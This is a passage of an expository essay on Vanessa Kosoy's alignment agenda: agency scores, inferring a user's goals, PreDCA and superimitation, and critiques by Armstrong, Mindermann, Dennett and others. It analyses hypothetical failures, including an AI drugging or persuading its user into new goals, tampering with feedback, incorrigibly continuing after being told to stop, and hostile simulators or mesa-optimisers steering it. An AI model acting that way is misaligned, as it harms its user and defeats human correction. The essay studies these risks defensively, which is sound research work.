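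| Choices | Values, coin-flip policies | Copying, coin-flip policies | Values, simple policies more likely | Copying, simple policies more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 521,000 | 0 | at most 521,000 | about 0 |
| 2 million | 1,052,000 | 1,000,000 | at most 990,000 | about 0 |
| 3 million | 1,583,000 | 2,000,000 | at most 990,000 | about 0 |

More evidence makes the coin-flip version worse, because the person's mistakes accumulate and each one slightly favours the goal under which it would be intentional.

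A real brain takes much longer to describe. If it has 100 trillion connections and each takes 10 bits, K(brain) is 10¹⁵ bits. At one choice per waking second, a person makes 1.7 billion choices in a lifetime, far too few for the copying goal to win. But this counts only deliberate acts as outputs. If we draw the boundary around the brain, we can instead count signals on a million nerve fibres, each of which either fires or doesn't in each hundredth of a second. The same life then contains 1.7 × 10¹⁷ two-way outputs, or 170 times K(brain), and the copying goal could win easily. With coin-flip policies, the inferred goal can therefore depend on how finely we divide the outputs, even if the agent stays the same.

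The right-hand columns show the effect of the remedy described earlier, which makes simple policies more likely in the draw. It limits every goal's optimisation score, not just the copying goal's, to about K(brain), however many choices the person makes.

### Short programs that optimise well

The same ceiling causes a problem for genuine goals. A reader of Kosoy's 2023 article pointed out that a program can pursue a goal very well and still be short. It only needs a description of the goal, a general method for searching through plans, and an instruction to search for an extremely long time. The instruction can also be short, because a fast-growing function can turn a small number into an enormous one.

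In the example of the made-up brain, suppose the search method takes 5,000 bits and the time limit takes 50. Adding the 10,000 bits for the person's values gives a policy of 15,050 bits. With a long enough search, this policy serves her values at least as well as she does. The first term of ADAM for her values is therefore at most 15,050 bits, and the difference is at most 5,050, even though her brain takes a million bits to describe.

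The same limit applies to other goals. If reward takes 1,000 bits to describe, the search program for reward takes 6,050, so the difference is still at most 5,050. The limit is the same for any goal that the search program can serve better than the person does, give or take the time limit. ADAM might still favour one of these goals if an even shorter policy did as well as the person on the others, but the million bits of her brain would add almost nothing to the score.

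Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expects this version of ADAM to be only a toy model. A realistic version would account for computing time when measuring a program's complexity. A search that would take billions of years could then no longer set the upper limit for someone who decides within a minute.

One of Kosoy's own conjectures supports the same conclusion. She suspects that if we feed coin flips into a program that produces policies, the policies' average agency score will not be much higher than the program's length. Most of the policies would be long but pointless. If physics is a short program with some randomness in it, then people are among its products, and the conjecture would limit their average score to about the length of the laws of physics plus directions for finding a person. Evolution needed an immense amount of computation to produce a brain, but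 a measure that ignores computing time leaves that computation out of the brain's score.

### Does the policy determine the goal?

Even with a suitable measure of complexity, two different goals might explain the same policy equally well. Kosoy has tried to find conditions under which this can't happen.

She starts with the easiest case, a perfect agent whose prior we know. She conjectured that if one policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, the functions must be *locally equivalent*. This means that near any given history, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for zero, one and two apples are equivalent to utilities of 10, 20 and 30. They aren't equivalent to 0, 1 and 4, because an agent with the latter utilities would give up one apple for a coin toss that might win two.

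As first stated, the conjecture is false. Suppose a perfect agent never goes into the cellar because there are better things upstairs. If we change its utility function so that everything after it enters the cellar is worth zero, it still has no reason to go there. The same policy is therefore optimal for both utility functions, although they disagree about the cellar. Another reader found two utility functions that differ in a less artificial way but share a very simple optimal policy. Kosoy has added a note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledging the problem and suggesting that other versions of the conjecture might be true.

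This matters if an AI is going to act on the inferred goal. The AI will have options that the person never had, and some will lead to outcomes she would like less than her present life. Her policy may show that she prefers her present life to such an outcome without showing whether she would find the outcome dull or unbearable.

Real people are also imperfect agents. Kosoy expects that a utility function can be inferred more or less exactly only as the agency score goes to infinity, when the agent has no room left to improve. At any finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever an AI gains by pursuing it more skilfully. She therefore thinks the theory has to give the AI a definite advantage over the person, such as faster computing hardware.

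### A goal about experiences or about the world

ADAM's utility functions assign numbers to sequences of the agent's own actions and observations. Suppose a woman pays for malaria nets in a country she will never visit. If we model her as a Cartesian agent like ADAM's, her goal has to be about something she observes, such as the charity's annual report. If we model her as a physicalist agent, her goal can be about which computations the universe runs. On Kosoy and Appel's view, these would include whatever computations make up the life of a child who didn't catch malaria. Two observers could therefore draw the same boundary around her brain and infer different goals.

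Kosoy has not decided which model to use for an AI's user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes three combinations:

- The user and the AI are both physicalist agents.
- The user is a Cartesian agent, and the AI uses a new framework that gives the user's viewpoint a special status. Kosoy has only an early sketch of how this would work.
- The user is a Cartesian agent and the AI is a physicalist one, so somebody has to translate the user's goal into a goal about computations.

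The translation could lose part of the goal because of what Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*, which in the original theory means that an agent can't assign negative value to a computation. The bridge transform shows that certain programs must be running, but it never rules out that others are running too. An agent that prepares for the worst will assume that any computation it wants to prevent is already running, so it sees no benefit in trying to prevent it. Such an AI would ignore the user's wish that nobody suffer. Kosoy hoped this might not matter much in practice, since the AI would have no strong incentive to create suffering either.

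David Matolcsi, who studied the theory for about three months under Kosoy's mentorship, argued in a mostly critical review in February 2023 that the monotonicity principle was a fatal flaw. In his example, an agent can get an ice cream by creating a hell in which people suffer for aeons. It does so, because the ice cream has positive value and the suffering counts as zero. Kosoy's best answer at the time was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room that could have held something good. Matolcsi replied that an agent might still put everyone on Earth into labour camps if this helped it colonise space a little sooner.

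Kosoy has since added a note that she has a "seemingly satisfactory" solution, and a post on a non-monotonic version of the theory followed in April 2025. She has also renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism. If the solution works, the case for treating people as physicalist agents becomes stronger, because the theory could then represent someone who cares about preventing suffering they will never see.

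Matolcsi had other doubts that repairing the mathematics would not remove. Even the simplest toy examples were difficult to calculate, which makes it hard to check whether an agent detector would find the agents we expect. He also questioned whether a theory of ideal agents can describe real ones. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but Matolcsi doubted that a better mathematical account of optimisation would have helped the British generals predict Napoleon's movements.

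Kosoy replies to such objections that a model can be useful without being exact. She notes that the sun has no precise centre of mass, partly because it isn't clear which particles belong to the sun, yet astronomers use the concept without difficulty. The comparison helps less when the question is where to draw the boundary, because any reasonable boundary for the sun puts its centre of mass in nearly the same place. In the example with 26 choices, moving the boundary from the body to the brain changed the inferred goal from fitness to reward.

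Progress since 2023 has mostly been in other parts of the programme. In a later review of her own article, Kosoy wrote that agents with an internal computer seemed increasingly important but still needed an in-depth analysis. A practical version of ADAM would also need a suitable way to describe environments within realistic computing limits, and she called the search for one "still very much open". That search had led her to what she calls ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may give several answers at once. The more recent papers she lists are about this and how quickly agents can learn to make good decisions, rather than about detecting agents.

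## Finding the user by cause and effect: precursor detection and its successors

An agent detector, if anyone could build one, would find a great many agents. Besides the user, they might include everyone else on Earth, animals, chess programs and perhaps aliens. An AI meant to serve one person has to identify her among them, and it can't do so by her agency score, because many other agents have high scores too.

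Kosoy's solution is to look for the person through cause and effect. The user could have prevented the AI from existing, and she interacts with it more closely than anyone else does. In 2022 Kosoy built these ideas into Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), the protocol that uses her original scoring rule. The AI considers many hypotheses about what the universe is like, and for each one it goes through these steps:

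1. Find the *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing.
2. If any precursor appears to be running a hostile simulation, discard the hypothesis.
3. Otherwise, decide which precursors are human.
4. Infer the human precursors' utility functions and combine them into a goal.

These steps define what the AI should aim for. A real AI could not go through every hypothesis, so it would have to approximate the result.

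### What counts as a precursor

Let G be the AI and let H be another agent that exists according to a hypothesis Θ. H is a precursor of G if there is some policy σ such that, if H followed σ, G's program would not run.

Suppose Maya starts an AI by pressing a button. She is a precursor, because one of her available policies is not to press it. Her cat is also a precursor, because it could have gnawed through the power cable the night before. So are any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. The definition requires only that the agent had some policy that would have prevented the AI from starting, however unlikely that policy was and whether or not the agent knew the AI was coming.

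The definition does exclude anything the AI creates. If the AI could build a robot whose only goal is to keep a lamp switched on, and then adopt that robot as its user, it would have a very easy job. But the robot's program runs only if the AI chooses to build it. The AI works out which programs are running without assuming what its own policy will be, so the robot is never listed as an agent. Kosoy kept the precursor test even after she had a more precise way to find the user, because without it the AI could manufacture a user.

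### When a hypothesis leaves no alternative

The definition fails in what should be the easiest case, where Θ fully determines what the user did. Suppose that, according to Θ, Maya pressed the button at nine o'clock. To test whether she is a precursor, we ask what would have happened if she hadn't. In Kosoy's theory, we do this by keeping only the possibilities in Θ in which Maya doesn't press the button. There are none, so the resulting hypothesis is inconsistent, and we can't use it to determine whether the AI would have run. Ordinary probability theory has a similar problem, because conditioning on an event with probability zero means dividing by zero.

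Kosoy calls this kind of supposition a *hard counterfactual*. It works when the hypothesis leaves H's behaviour open. An agent can usually assume that its own future actions are open in this way, but not that other people's past actions are.

She considered two ways the problem might resolve itself. A hypothesis that fixes Maya's choice might take so many bits to describe that it gets little weight. Or Maya's choice might depend on the AI's policy. For example, Maya might have studied the AI's design, predicted what it would do, and pressed the button only because she liked the prediction. In that case her choice is not fixed in advance and the test works.

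A hypothesis that leaves open whether Maya presses the button causes a different problem. Kosoy's agents prepare for the worst case, which here is that the AI never exists. Nothing the AI does could guarantee a better result than that, so the hypothesis is likely to have no effect on its planning.

Her proposed repair is a *soft counterfactual*, which also uses coarser versions of Θ. A coarser hypothesis allows everything that Θ allows and more besides. Maya's case has at least these versions:

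| Hypothesis | Result if Maya leaves the button alone |
|---|---|
| Maya presses the button, and the AI runs only if she does | Inconsistent |
| Maya presses the button | Inconsistent |
| The AI runs only if Maya presses the button | The AI does not run |
| Anything can happen | The AI may or may not run |

The third version correctly identifies Maya as a precursor. Kosoy first suggested examining any coarser hypotheses that are not much more complex than Θ. She later proposed taking all of them at once, giving simpler ones more weight, then applying the counterfactual to the whole collection and rescaling what remains.

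In Maya's case, the two inconsistent versions would disappear. But "anything can happen" would remain, and because it is the shortest to describe, it could outweigh the version that connects the button to the AI. Many agents might then look like possible precursors. Kosoy said one of her main concerns about the protocol was that the definition of a precursor might have conceptual holes.

She has also sketched another definition of causation between programs, which applies the bridge transform twice. The first application determines which programs are running, and the second determines which programs affect whether the others run. She saw two natural ways to set up the second and was not sure which was right.

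### Sorting the precursors

The list of precursors is still far too long, so PreDCA needs a classifier. Kosoy wanted it to label humans as benign, hostile simulators as malign, and the other non-human agents in the AI's real past as irrelevant. The classifier could use the optimisation score, the computing resources an agent appears to have, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever is known about other AIs.

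The "irrelevant" label can keep the AI from discarding a true hypothesis. In her shorter outline of the protocol, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If there really are aliens who could have invaded Earth, that rule would make the AI discard the true hypothesis. With the three labels, the AI can keep a hypothesis that includes these aliens, as long as the classifier can distinguish them from simulators. That could be difficult, since both may be highly intelligent and have enormous computers.

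Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier. She thought it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

Once the AI has found the human precursors, it still has to combine their goals. Kosoy suggested aggregating their utility functions within each hypothesis. To combine the results across hypotheses, the AI could put the aggregates on a common scale, or choose between policies by a vote in which more probable hypotheses get more votes.

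### Why a hypothesis with a hostile simulator has to go

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the attack that this step is meant to prevent. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses might conclude that it lives in a simulation run by a civilisation in a universe with simple laws. This hypothesis could fit the AI's observations as well as the ordinary one does, and it might be shorter, because the ordinary hypothesis has to describe our complicated world. If it were 10 bits shorter, the AI would initially consider it 1,024 times as likely. The AI's belief in the simulators is enough for this to matter, even if they don't exist.

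If the AI believed that simulators were running its world, it would count them as precursors, since they could have switched off the simulation. Their goals might then become part of the AI's goal. PreDCA therefore discards the whole simulation hypothesis. If it only left the simulators out of the aggregate, the AI would still plan for a world in which they control what happens next.

Kosoy hoped the same step would help with a more ordinary attack, in which a program the AI runs on an external computer turns out to be hostile and breaks out. If this only works when the AI chooses to run the program, discarding the hypotheses that would lead to that choice should prevent the attack.

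Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, has also suggested a field called "metacosmology", the study of which simple physical laws produce intelligent life, what such beings would want and what resources they would have. In principle, researchers could use the answers to design an "atheist prior", a set of starting beliefs that excludes simulation hypotheses, though she thinks this might be very difficult in practice. The knowledge could also be dangerous, so she thinks people would have to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

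### Finding the nearest precursor

Even a perfect classifier would leave as candidates every human whose actions could have prevented the AI from being created, including Maya's great-grandparents and possibly some earlier hominids. Kosoy therefore added a test to identify the user by measuring how closely each agent interacts with the AI.

The test uses *mutual information*, which measures how much we learn about one variable by observing another. For variables X and Y it is

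I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. For example, if a screen shows the result of a fair coin flip, its mutual information with what a viewer sees is 1 bit if she always reads it correctly, about half a bit if she misreads it 11% of the time, and zero if she can't see the screen.

To measure one agent's influence on another, we imagine that the first acts at random for a while, and we calculate the mutual information between those random actions and what the second observes. Randomising the actions matters because two agents can behave similarly without affecting each other. Two office workers might both leave at five because they have the same contract, but if one left at a random time, the other would still leave at five.

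Applying this measure across time produces two regions that Kosoy calls *causal cones*. The future cone contains every point in other agents' lives that the AI can affect from the moment it starts. The past cone contains every point at which another agent can affect what the AI observes by some later time t. An agent that is in both cones at once can receive something from the AI and send something back before t. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor that can do this for the smallest t.

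Suppose Maya's AI displays 100 random characters from a set of 64. Each character carries 6 bits, so the display carries 600. Within a minute, Maya can read them all and press 20 keys on a 64-key keyboard, which would carry 120 bits back if she pressed them at random. The other figures in this table are invented:

| Candidate | Fastest round trip | Received from the AI in one minute | Sent to the AI in one minute |
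|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2 seconds | 600 bits | 120 bits |
| Her cat | 1 second | 10 bits | 5 bits |
| A colleague down the corridor | 5 minutes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Aliens 4 light years away | over 8 years | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The cat responds faster than Maya, jumping at a beep before she has finished reading the first line, so the classifier would have to eliminate it. Kosoy also described a version that uses the amount of information. We choose a time limit t so that we expect only the user to be in both cones, and the AI picks the agent that stays in both at the highest threshold of mutual information. With a limit of one minute, Maya passes at any threshold up to 120 bits, while the cat fails at any threshold above 5 bits.

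Kosoy's own reason for this version was that information doesn't flow equally well in both directions. The user can see every symbol that the AI displays, but the AI's sensors may not pick up every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain. Choosing the highest threshold means that nobody has to decide in advance how much the AI should be able to detect. (This already raises the question of whether the user's outputs are key presses or nerve signals, which we consider later along with the other nested candidates.)

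The test doesn't remove the need to detect hostile simulators. Kosoy thought they might be able to arrange a simulation in which one of them was the nearest precursor.

### Only the past counts

After the AI finds Maya, it infers her goal from the policy she had before the AI began to influence her. Without this rule, the AI could satisfy Maya by changing what she wants instead of changing the world.

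Suppose Maya wants a cure for her brother's illness, and the AI estimates that its best effort would achieve 60% of what she wants. It could instead persuade or drug her into wanting only a blank wall, and then satisfy her completely. If the AI serves whatever goal Maya has at the time, the wall scores 100% and the cure 60%. If it serves the goal she had beforehand, the wall scores close to zero. The AI also has nothing to gain by tampering with a feedback button or rating form, because its goal doesn't depend on either.

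Under this rule, the AI can use Maya's whole policy, which her program specifies, and not just a record of what she did. But many programs could have produced the same behaviour, so the AI needs a way to choose between them. In Leake's summary of PreDCA, it chooses the program with the highest agency score, while *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that the choice should probably depend on description length.

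The AI can't observe the past, so it has to reconstruct it from the evidence that remains. In the comments on a summary of PreDCA by the researcher Martín Soto, someone asked what would happen if that evidence were destroyed or false evidence were planted. Soto replied that an AI capable enough to be dangerous should also be able to notice the traces such tampering leaves. The commenter agreed that there would be traces but asked whether there would be enough of them and whether anyone could put a bound on that, and nobody offered a bound.

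People also change their minds for good reasons. If Maya later reads a book that convinces her she was wrong about something important, the AI will keep serving her earlier goal. That is fine if the earlier goal included following her future judgement, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that it did. Soto listed among the things that have to go right that maximising the utility functions of people alive today leaves room for moral progress, or that we are content with the result if it doesn't.

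### Kosoy's concerns and Soto's objection

In 2022, Kosoy gave three main concerns about PreDCA: the definition of a precursor might have gaps, there was no plan for the classifier, and the AI would be *incorrigible*, meaning that it would not reliably let people correct it. Once it was confident that it had found its user and her goal, it would defer to her only as far as that goal required. If it had inferred the wrong goal, it might carry on after Maya told it to stop.

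She thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce this danger. She also suggested combining the protocol with what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which is meant to keep an AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance.

Soto raised a different problem, which concerns how the AI finds its hypotheses in the first place. Researchers worry about *mesa-optimisers*, programs with goals of their own that arise inside a learning system. Kosoy had argued that in PreDCA these could arise only within a hypothesis, for example as simulators. The AI learns which hypotheses are true and then calculates the best policy, and she suspected that the calculation could not produce a new agent because it involves no learning. (She acknowledged that modern systems often don't separate learning from calculation so neatly.)

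But a real AI can't compare all possible hypotheses, so it has to take shortcuts. Soto suggested that a mesa-optimiser could arise in the processes that carry out those shortcuts. No filter on hypotheses would catch it, because it would not appear in any hypothesis, but it could still influence which hypotheses the AI kept. For example, it might favour one whose model of Maya was slightly wrong in a way that led the AI to serve the mesa-optimiser's goal.

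Kosoy replied that instead of relying on such shortcuts, the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Researchers would have proved this convergence or at least have good reason to conjecture it. Similar proofs already exist for some simpler learning methods. She treated attacks on the computer itself as a side effect of running programs. The AI could start with the belief that the vast majority of programs are harmless, so that it would neither avoid all computation nor be too confident that computing was safe. She also hoped for a theorem that would rule out undesirable hypotheses altogether, though its exact assumptions were not yet settled.

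Soto accepted that he had underestimated the role of mathematical guarantees in the protocol. But when he added this exchange to his summary, a commenter objected that PreDCA seemed to deal with mesa-optimisers by assuming that a future learning theory would deal with them. Soto also found the solution underwhelming as stated, because its central piece was missing. This criticism seems fair. Kosoy's reply explains what a solution would have to prove, but a shortcut that works well in practice without such a proof would still be open to Soto's objection.

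### From precursors to a loop in a room

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (19 April 2023) renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. *Superimitation* means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals significantly better than that agent does. An ordinary imitator of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess, but a superimitator would work out that the player was trying to win, and would then play much stronger moves.

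The new version puts less emphasis on who could have prevented the AI. Kosoy imagines the AI waking up in a room with its user. The user can see everything the AI displays on a terminal, and the AI can use a camera to see much of what the user does. Early in its history, the AI therefore has a short causal loop with the user that it has with nobody else. Looking for this loop replaces looking for the nearest precursor, though both rely on a quick exchange in both directions.

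The full procedure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is shorter than the one for PreDCA. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and looks for the user among them. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function inferred under each.

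Ensuring that the room contains only one agent becomes very important. In a footnote, Kosoy warns that a badly set agency threshold or an extra agent in the room could produce the AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing that an insect has got in with him. If the detector counted Maya's cat as an agent and the cat was also in a tight loop with the AI, the AI might find two users and discard the true hypothesis, or it might miss Maya and serve the cat.

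Different hypotheses may contain different users, and adding up their utilities could neglect some of them. Kosoy therefore suggests an optional step called Nash bargaining, which chooses the policy that maximises the product of the users' gains over a fallback policy. For example, the AI would choose a policy that gives two possible users gains of 4 each (a product of 16) over one that gives them 9 and 1 (a product of 9), even though the total gain is smaller. The bargain also depends on each possible user's beliefs, so the AI has to infer those as well.

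Kosoy doesn't work out the details for groups of real people. She speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could affect the creation of it or similar AIs, which would bring back something like the precursors.

### Would the user believe in the simulators too?

The 2023 procedure has no separate step for hostile simulators and relies instead on an idea Kosoy had already suggested as a possible replacement for PreDCA's filter. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence.

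Suppose a civilisation simulates everything Maya's AI sees. The AI is watching Maya closely, so a convincing simulation has to include her. In Kosoy's theory, Maya is a computation, and she should expect to have the experiences of any copy of that computation, wherever it runs. She therefore has as much reason as the AI to believe that she is being simulated. If the AI comes to believe they are in a simulation, Maya would too with good enough reasoning, so the AI is still acting on beliefs that she would endorse. This matters because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an aligned AI as one that approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs.

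A Cartesian agent lacks this protection because its hypotheses are about its own observations. An AI with far more influence than Maya could therefore think it much more likely that somebody was simulating it than simulating her.

The argument has several gaps. The simulators might succeed with a crude copy of Maya that she wouldn't recognise as herself. Kosoy thinks this is unclear, because the copy would have to be good enough for the AI not to notice the difference. She suggests that the agent detector could be made to accept crude copies. Maya may also not be a physicalist agent. Her starting assumptions may differ from those programmed into the AI, which could matter if the AI made an irreversible mistake before their beliefs converged.

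When Kosoy first described the idea, she also worried that it might work only for agents with similar utility functions. The argument would then be circular, because the AI would need to share Maya's goal before we could trust it to find that goal. She thought the circularity might be avoidable but did not know how to avoid it.

### Computational Superimitation

Kosoy later renamed the protocol again, to Computational Superimitation (COSI), in an undated note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published on 2 April 2025, still used the old name for the underlying theory, and the note was in place by May 2026. If she renamed the theory and the protocol together, she did so between those dates.

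The note renames the procedure without changing it, so the 2023 version is still the fullest statement of the proposal. Kosoy described that version as an informal model. She expected to turn it into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then make the assumptions more realistic one by one. Much of that work depends on the agency score and the theory of learning, which she considered more urgent.

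Kosoy's most recent comments are mainly about when somebody should build a superintelligent AI based on COSI. A critic worried that she and Appel might decide by themselves that they had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy, research lead at CORAL, replied that she does hope to see one based on COSI or a descendant of it, but the theory would first have to be much more developed. Researchers would also have to check its assumptions against other sciences and in scaled-down models. Finally, it would have to be infeasible to wait any longer because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to agree on a pause. She supports a global moratorium that would apply to her own group. Without one, she would not promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.

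## The view that behaviour alone cannot fix the boundary

Kosoy assumes in both her agent detector and her search for the user that the agent boundary can be discovered. The opposing view is that the observer has to supply it.

A shop assistant refuses a refund because head office has a rule against refunds without a receipt. The customer's lawyer treats the company as the agent because he would sue the company, while the assistant's friend treats her as the agent and asks why she didn't bend the rule. The lawyer and the friend draw the boundary differently because they have different purposes. They may agree about every physical detail of what happened, and watching the shop for longer would not show that either of them was wrong.

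When we want to help somebody, drawing the boundary can amount to a value judgement. Suppose a smoker craves cigarettes but has resolved to quit. A helper who treats her planning as the agent will hide the cigarettes, while one who treats her whole brain as the agent may fetch them. Neuroscientists might identify which part of her brain produces the craving, but that wouldn't settle how much weight the craving deserves.

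Abel and colleagues make a general case for this view. They say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before testing any of these four conditions. For example, when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could say that the wall performs the action of falling, unless we decide to trace the cause back to the ball and its operator. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong because they also suggest that some choices might predict or explain a system's behaviour better than others. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

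### One policy, many goals

A mathematical result about a related problem also supports the view. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that knows a person's complete policy and has to infer the person's goal. Because people make mistakes, the AI also has to infer the person's *planner*, the rule that turns a goal into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The AI must therefore find a planner and a goal that together produce the policy.

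Suppose a man passes a bakery on his way to work. If he has had breakfast, he walks past, and if he has skipped it, he buys a pastry. His policy for his whole life takes 1,000 bits to describe. This number and the other lengths in this table are invented.

| What he wants | How he chooses | Length of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what he does | Always takes the best option | 1,010 bits |
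| To do the opposite of what he does | Always takes the worst option | 1,015 bits |
| Nothing | Follows his policy regardless | 1,010 bits |
| To avoid pastries | Chooses well, except when hungry | 1,200 bits |
| To eat pastries | Chooses badly, except when hungry | 1,205 bits |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour. Most people would pick the fourth, but the first three are much shorter. Running the planner on the goal gives back the policy, and that step needs only a short program, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. Each of the first three pairs is the policy plus a few extra bits, so its length is close to the minimum. The fifth pair comes from the fourth by reversing both the goal and the planner. These reversals cancel out and take very few bits to describe.

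Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a goal are short. They only conjecture that the fourth kind of pair is longer than the first three, partly because a full account of a person's biases has to include how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds after hearing an argument.

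The conjecture could be wrong. If the brain does contain something like a goal and a planner, the shortest description of the man's policy might use them. The fourth pair would then be about as short as the first, but so would the fifth, so we still could not choose among the three by length.

The choice between the fourth and fifth pairs matters a great deal to the man. An assistant that inferred the fourth would suggest a route that avoids the bakery, while one that inferred the fifth would bring him a pastry every morning. More observation can't settle the question, because the assistant already knows everything he would do. If an AI knows nothing about the planner, its worst-case loss is at least half the maximum possible loss, whatever it does.

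*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* grants that most people usually find it obvious what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

### From the planner to the boundary

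Armstrong and Mindermann take the agent boundary as given, as does other work on inverse reinforcement learning. But the man's hunger could be placed on either side of it. In the fourth pair, hunger interferes with his planning. If we draw the boundary around the planning part of his brain, hunger becomes part of the environment, and the planner chooses well whenever it controls the choice. Moving the boundary can turn a bias into an obstacle, so it gives an observer much of the freedom that Armstrong and Mindermann get from changing the planner.

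Their theorem still doesn't apply directly to boundaries. The proof allows any planner, even one that ignores the goal, but a boundary has to enclose something that exists, and experiments can test whether it does. If we cut a nerve and the arm stops moving, we learn something about which signals control the arm. Kosoy's bridge transform would similarly rule out the rock that supposedly plays chess.

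So the argument supports the claim that several boundaries can pass every test of whether they are real, but not the stronger claim that every boundary is as good as any other. The man has a body, a brain and a planning part, and we could learn more from further experiments about how each one works without learning which one is the man whose goal we want to know.

### Kosoy's reply

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Armstrong and Mindermann's argument but disagrees with it. Kosoy thinks behaviour can reveal a goal if we use a suitable measure, and her agency score already prevents the goal "do exactly what he does" from getting the highest score.

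Her approach also has no planner to adjust, because it scores each goal by how well the agent serves it. Suppose the man skips breakfast on 4 of 20 mornings, and each random policy is a coin flip every morning. "Avoid pastries" fits 16 mornings and has an optimisation score of 7.40 bits. "Eat pastries" fits 4 and scores 0.002 bits. "Do the opposite of what he does" never fits and scores zero. Scoring goals this way removes the reversed pairs, which simplicity alone could not do.

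But the goal "eat a pastry when hungry and walk past otherwise" fits all 20 mornings and scores 20 bits. It beats "avoid pastries" unless its description is at least 12.6 bits longer. Making simple policies more likely in the random draw would shrink both scores, but I see no reason it would favour avoiding pastries. The man may tell his wife every evening that he wishes he hadn't gone in, but if his weakness is regular enough to state in a few words, the measure can wrongly count it as part of what he wants.

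Kosoy's measure therefore also relies on an assumption, that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call this a normative assumption. Kosoy might not object, because she argues that asking whether an AI is good or safe only makes sense if we already treat people as agents with more or less well-defined values. She also wants the policy to include more than visible behaviour, so the man's thoughts on the way to the bakery could count as evidence.

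The remaining disagreement is about where the extra assumption comes from. Kosoy hopes that a general theory of agents will supply it, so that nobody has to decide case by case which human failings are mistakes. This would be a big advantage, but the theory isn't finished, and her conjecture that a perfect agent's policy determines its goal is false as first stated.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of agency as something an observer attributes. We can predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits (the *physical stance*) or from what its makers designed it to do (the *design stance*). But it is usually much easier to predict the move by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move (the *intentional stance*).

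He didn't think it was useful to take this stance towards everything. In one of his examples, a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This fits everything the lectern does, but we learn nothing new from it. The stance is worth taking when it picks out a real pattern that lets us predict more with less effort.

Prediction can support more than one boundary. It helps to treat the company as an agent when predicting whether the shop will give refunds next month, and to treat the assistant as one when predicting when she will take her lunch break. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* also points out that we attribute goals for reasons other than prediction. It describes a *preference stance*, which we take to find out what somebody wants so that we can provide it. The boundary that best predicts a smoker's behaviour might not be the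 one she would want a helper to use.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* turns Dennett's idea into mathematics. A reading of a system consists of an imagined environment and a success signal, which the system may never receive. The reading is permissible if the system's policy maximises the chance of at least one success in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible reading, though it may be trivial, and most have several.

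A robot presses a left button once and then presses a right button for ever. On one reading, it wants to open a door and believes that exactly one of the buttons works, with a 60% chance that the left one does. On another, it wants the same thing but believes that the door opens only after a press on the left button followed by one on the right. Its policy is optimal under both readings. Someone who wanted to help the robot might look for the working button on the first reading and check the order of the presses on the second.

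In the first reading, the attributed beliefs also have to change over time. After the robot presses the left button, its behaviour is optimal if we say it now believes that the right button works. It gets no signal from the first press, but if it still gave the left button a 60% chance of working, it ought to press it again at some point, and it never does. The paper shows that, in general, we can update the attributed beliefs as if the system had not yet succeeded, even if it has. The robot loses nothing by acting this way, because its later actions don't matter if the first press opened the door.

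All this freedom remains even after we fix the robot's inputs and outputs. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to limit this freedom by separating how a system organises itself from how an observer describes it. In their example, the bacterium *E. coli* switches off genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means that oxygen will soon run out. The cell uses the distinction between warm and cold to regulate its genes, whether or not anyone is watching. This is a good reply to the claim that agency exists only in an observer's description, but it doesn't single out one boundary, because a cell, an organ and an animal can all be organised in this way.

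### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test that uses more than a system's actual behaviour. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

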